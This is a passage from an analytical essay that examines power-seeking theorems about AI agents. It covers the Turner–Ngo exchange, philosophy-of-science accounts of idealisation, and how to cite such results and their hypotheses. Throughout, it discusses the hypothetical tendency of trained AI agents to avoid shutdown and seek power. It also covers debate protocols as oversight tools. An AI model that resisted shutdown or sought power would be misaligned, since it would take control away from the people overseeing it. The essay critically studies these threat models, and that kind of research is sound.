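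Before leaving the discussion, Ngo briefly raised two more doubts. First, instrumental convergence is about how a trained agent pursues the goals it has learned, while reward is part of the training. Second, the learned goals might be very unlike reward functions. Neural networks might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for consequences, in which case training on almost any reward function would produce agents that don't seek power. Turner agreed that this mattered, but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

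He later changed his mind and added a note above his original reply, saying that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that not listening to Ngo "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He doesn't date the note, but in a 2022 paper he and Tadepalli already warned that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that tries to maximise it. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", that is, about agents that plan with their own utility function, defined over the concepts they use to think about the future.

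This changes the target system but not the proofs. Applying the theorems now requires showing that a trained system plans with an internal utility function, and that such functions are spread over outcomes roughly as the theorem counts them. Turner's reversal therefore removes the need for one doubtful bridge claim, that trained agents resemble optimal policies for their reward, but it does not resolve the dispute about equal counting.

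### Idealised models in other sciences

Ngo and Turner were continuing an old argument in the philosophy of science. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories, and finds little sign that philosophers are converging on what justifies it. In *Galilean* idealisation, a scientist simplifies a problem to make it tractable and plans to put the complications back later. *Minimalist* idealisation keeps only the causes that matter most to the result. The third kind uses *multiple models* that distort the same system in different ways. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that these kinds are distinct and that each has its own justification.

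Turner defends the simplified "spherical cow" model as a Galilean idealization, so the defence depends partly on later work removing the simplifications, and readers can check whether anyone has done so. Turner and Tadepalli extended the model to agents that choose imperfectly, and much of the result still held. Krakovna and Kramar added training, but had to assume that it is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training.

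Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account of putting complications back into a model has itself become too idealised. Using examples from physics, they relax the requirement for how close a model must come to a more realistic one before the comparison can justify using it. By this standard, a defender of the power-seeking theorem doesn't need an exact model of a trained neural network, but does need some comparison with a more realistic agent.

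In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne argues that an idealisation can help explain something without being "controllable or harmless". If he is right, optimal policies could help explain why power is useful for many goals even if nobody can say how far real agents are from optimal. But that explanation alone would not be enough to predict that a particular system will pursue power.

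The philosopher Nancy Cartwright was more critical in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (1999). An experimenter can remove friction to see what gravity does by itself, and a model can do something similar if its unrealistic assumptions only remove disturbances. Cartwright argued that the assumptions in many economic models do more than this, because economists have few general principles and add structural details until they can derive a result. The result may then depend on those details.

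The single shutdown state is a detail of this kind. It doesn't remove a disturbance, and replacing it with eight parked positions reversed the result. Assuming optimality is closer to ignoring friction, because it removes the agent's mistakes, but Ngo objected that it also replaces the process by which real agents choose.

The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that modellers compare several models that simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the conclusion probably doesn't come from any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models might agree because of something they share rather than because of anything in the world. Agreement doesn't establish the conclusion unless we know that at least one of the models is right.

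Their objection applies closely to the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, and Tarsney use quite different agents, and all find that staying on or having power is useful for most goals. This agreement is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on, for example, adding up rewards over time. But all four assume that swapping two outcomes in a goal doesn't change the goal's weight, so their agreement can't support that assumption. Gallow also treats goals symmetrically, but he varies the decisions the agent faces and finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

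Weisberg later defended Levins but explained the purpose of comparing models differently. Agreement among models helps a scientist identify the shared structure behind a result, but finding out whether the real system has that structure requires separate evidence. On this account, comparing theorems can help find the hypothesis that carries the conclusion, but it doesn't confirm that hypothesis.

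### When a strong hypothesis is acceptable

Almost every useful theorem has unrealistic hypotheses, so lack of realism can't disqualify one. These disputes suggest four better tests.

1. The paper states the hypothesis in a form that readers can check.
2. Someone knows in which direction, or by how much, the conclusion goes wrong if the hypothesis fails.
3. The conclusion survives small, realistic changes to the hypothesis.
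4. Someone can test the hypothesis in the target system.

A paper can state a hypothesis precisely and still leave readers unable to tell when it holds. One critic of the power-seeking paper accepted that its main claim fails in some environments, but complained that the paper gives no reasonably simple description of those where it holds. His counterexample resembles a one-way street with four parking places, each with a reward between 0 and 1, where a patient driver can stay in one place or drive on to the next. The POWER of the first place is about 4/5 and that of the second about 3/4, so the driver seeks more POWER by staying. But staying for good is optimal only if the first place is the best of the four, which happens a quarter of the time. The theorem's conditions exclude this case, though few readers would guess that from a summary.

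An inaccurate assumption can be justified if its error makes the guarantee more cautious. Doubly-efficient debate assumes that the liar has unlimited computing power. Real liars have less, so the guarantee is stronger than it needs to be. The original debate theorem also assumes unlimited power for the honest debater, which makes its guarantee too optimistic because real honest debaters are limited.

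Sometimes we can also calculate the size of the error. Take an agent that chooses between death, a cherry and an apple, with rewards drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. If it always takes the best, it chooses death a third of the time. If it may settle for anything within ε of the best, death is an acceptable choice with probability

(1 − ε³)/3 + ε,

which is about 43 percent at ε = 0.1 and 53 percent at ε = 0.2. Someone who could show that a system always comes within 0.1 of the best outcome would therefore know how far to trust the prediction. Turner's defence of optimal policies as a starting point works well for such a system. Ngo's example of the human brain suggests that most real agents are nowhere near that close, and then the calculation gives no useful limit.

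The test of small changes works only if the changes might actually occur. Adding a 1 percent risk of death to each fruit left the earlier count unchanged, which is reassuring about irregular environments. But this result has no bearing on training that favours some goals over others, which changes a different hypothesis.

Researchers could test part of the optimal-play hypothesis by planting a flaw in a long argument and recording how often experts find it. They can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone maximises or minimises her rewards.

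The power-seeking claim can be hard to test for another reason. One commenter argues in its defence that current AI systems aren't powerful enough for their behaviour to count against it, and points to economics, biology and computer security for support. If that's right, the behaviour of current systems can't confirm the claim either, and someone has to argue that future AI systems will resemble firms or organisms in the relevant way.

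### Four uses and their bridge claims

A hypothesis can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another, because different uses need different bridge claims.

| Use | Example | What the bridge claim must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a method | Nobody can infer values from behaviour without further assumptions | The real method has no information or assumptions that the idealised observer lacks |
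| Showing that a protocol can exist | A weak judge can learn the truth from stronger debaters | Very little, if the opponent claimed that no such protocol was possible |
| Predicting behaviour | A trained agent will avoid shutdown | The agent has goals of the assumed kind, pursues them well enough, and is as likely to have each goal as the forecast assumes |
| Supporting a safety case | A system trained by debate will be honest | Every hypothesis holds for this system, including when something else has gone wrong |

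A theorem that rules out a method is stronger if its assumptions are unrealistically generous to that method, as when Armstrong and Mindermann assume an all-seeing observer. But their theorem rules out only methods that assume nothing about how the person chooses. RLHF does make such an assumption, so it would be a mistake to cite the theorem against RLHF as a whole.

Turner proposed a related use in his exchange with Ngo. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate in two moves. Similarly, suppose someone claims that an AI system whose only goal is making paperclips would keep people alive to trade with them. Anyone can challenge this by describing a policy that produces more paperclips, such as taking people's resources. The challenge works if the system can find a policy that people have already found, even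 if the system isn't optimal. This seems to be the best use of reasoning about optimal agents, although it still takes the system's goal as given.

An existence result needs little evidence about real systems, because it answers a claim that something is impossible. The debate theorem is therefore enough to answer someone who makes such a claim about weak judges, but not someone who doubts that anyone can train the debaters.

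Using a theorem to make forecasts requires much more, and Ngo's objections are strongest against this use. In a safety case, errors are also harmful, and they may occur just when people need the protection. In Carey's example of a faulty robot, the programming error that made an off switch necessary also removed the robot's reason to defer. A developer who relies on a theorem in a safety case should therefore ask whether the same fault could both cause the danger and make the theorem's hypothesis false.

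### Keeping the hypothesis in the sentence

Good citations can be short. When Turner and Tadepalli build on the 2021 theorem, they specify agents that maximise the utility of their final state, and add that the earlier paper calls this "average-reward optimality". This tells a reader that the result about shutdown doesn't cover agents that discount the future. Tarsney describes the broader thesis as a default tendency of agents with most possible goals to seek power, "at least if they're instrumentally rational". Thorstad writes that power-seeking theorems "seek to give formal articulation" to the worry about AI systems, which doesn't commit him to saying that they establish it.

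Other sentences lose a condition. The table pairs three of them with versions that restore it.

| Original wording | What is missing | A version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, in the exchange with Ngo: "most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals" | Optimal policies, and the meaning of "most" | If an agent can stay forever in shutdown or in at least one other state, then for at least half of the permutations of any reward function, avoiding shutdown gives at least as high an average reward |
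| *The Veto Variable*, on Krakovna and Kramar's theorem: "from optimality to training-compatibility" | The agent still acts optimally for the goal it has learned | From optimality for any reward function to optimality for one drawn evenly from those that fit the training |
| Irving and colleagues: "DEBATE = PSPACE" | Optimal play, and a judge suited to the problem | For every problem in PSPACE there is a feasible judge who gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally |

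None of these sentences is careless in its original context. Turner, for instance, was writing a forum comment and supplied the condition as soon as Ngo questioned him. But someone may repeat the short sentence elsewhere without its condition, so it is safer to put the condition in the same sentence as the conclusion than in the next one.

A citation can't include every hypothesis, and most can be left out. Someone citing the power-seeking theorem about shutdown needs to state that it counts reward functions equally, because critics dispute that assumption, but can omit that the environment has finitely many states, because hardly anyone doubts the conclusion for that reason. Another paper citing the same theorem might need to state a different condition, because which hypothesis carries the conclusion depends on the claim the author wants to support.

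It also helps to state the theorem and the bridge claim in separate sentences. "Turner and colleagues prove that trained AI systems will probably resist shutdown" presents an empirical forecast as if it had been proved. A fairer version is: "Turner and colleagues prove that, when shutdown is one of several states where an agent could stay, avoiding it maximises average reward for at least half of the permutations of any reward function. If training is no more likely to produce goals that favour shutdown than the same goals with two outcomes swapped, an agent that pursues its goal well is at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to choose it. There is little direct evidence about whether training works this way." A critic can accept the first sentence and dispute the second, and both sides can see from the third what evidence they would need.
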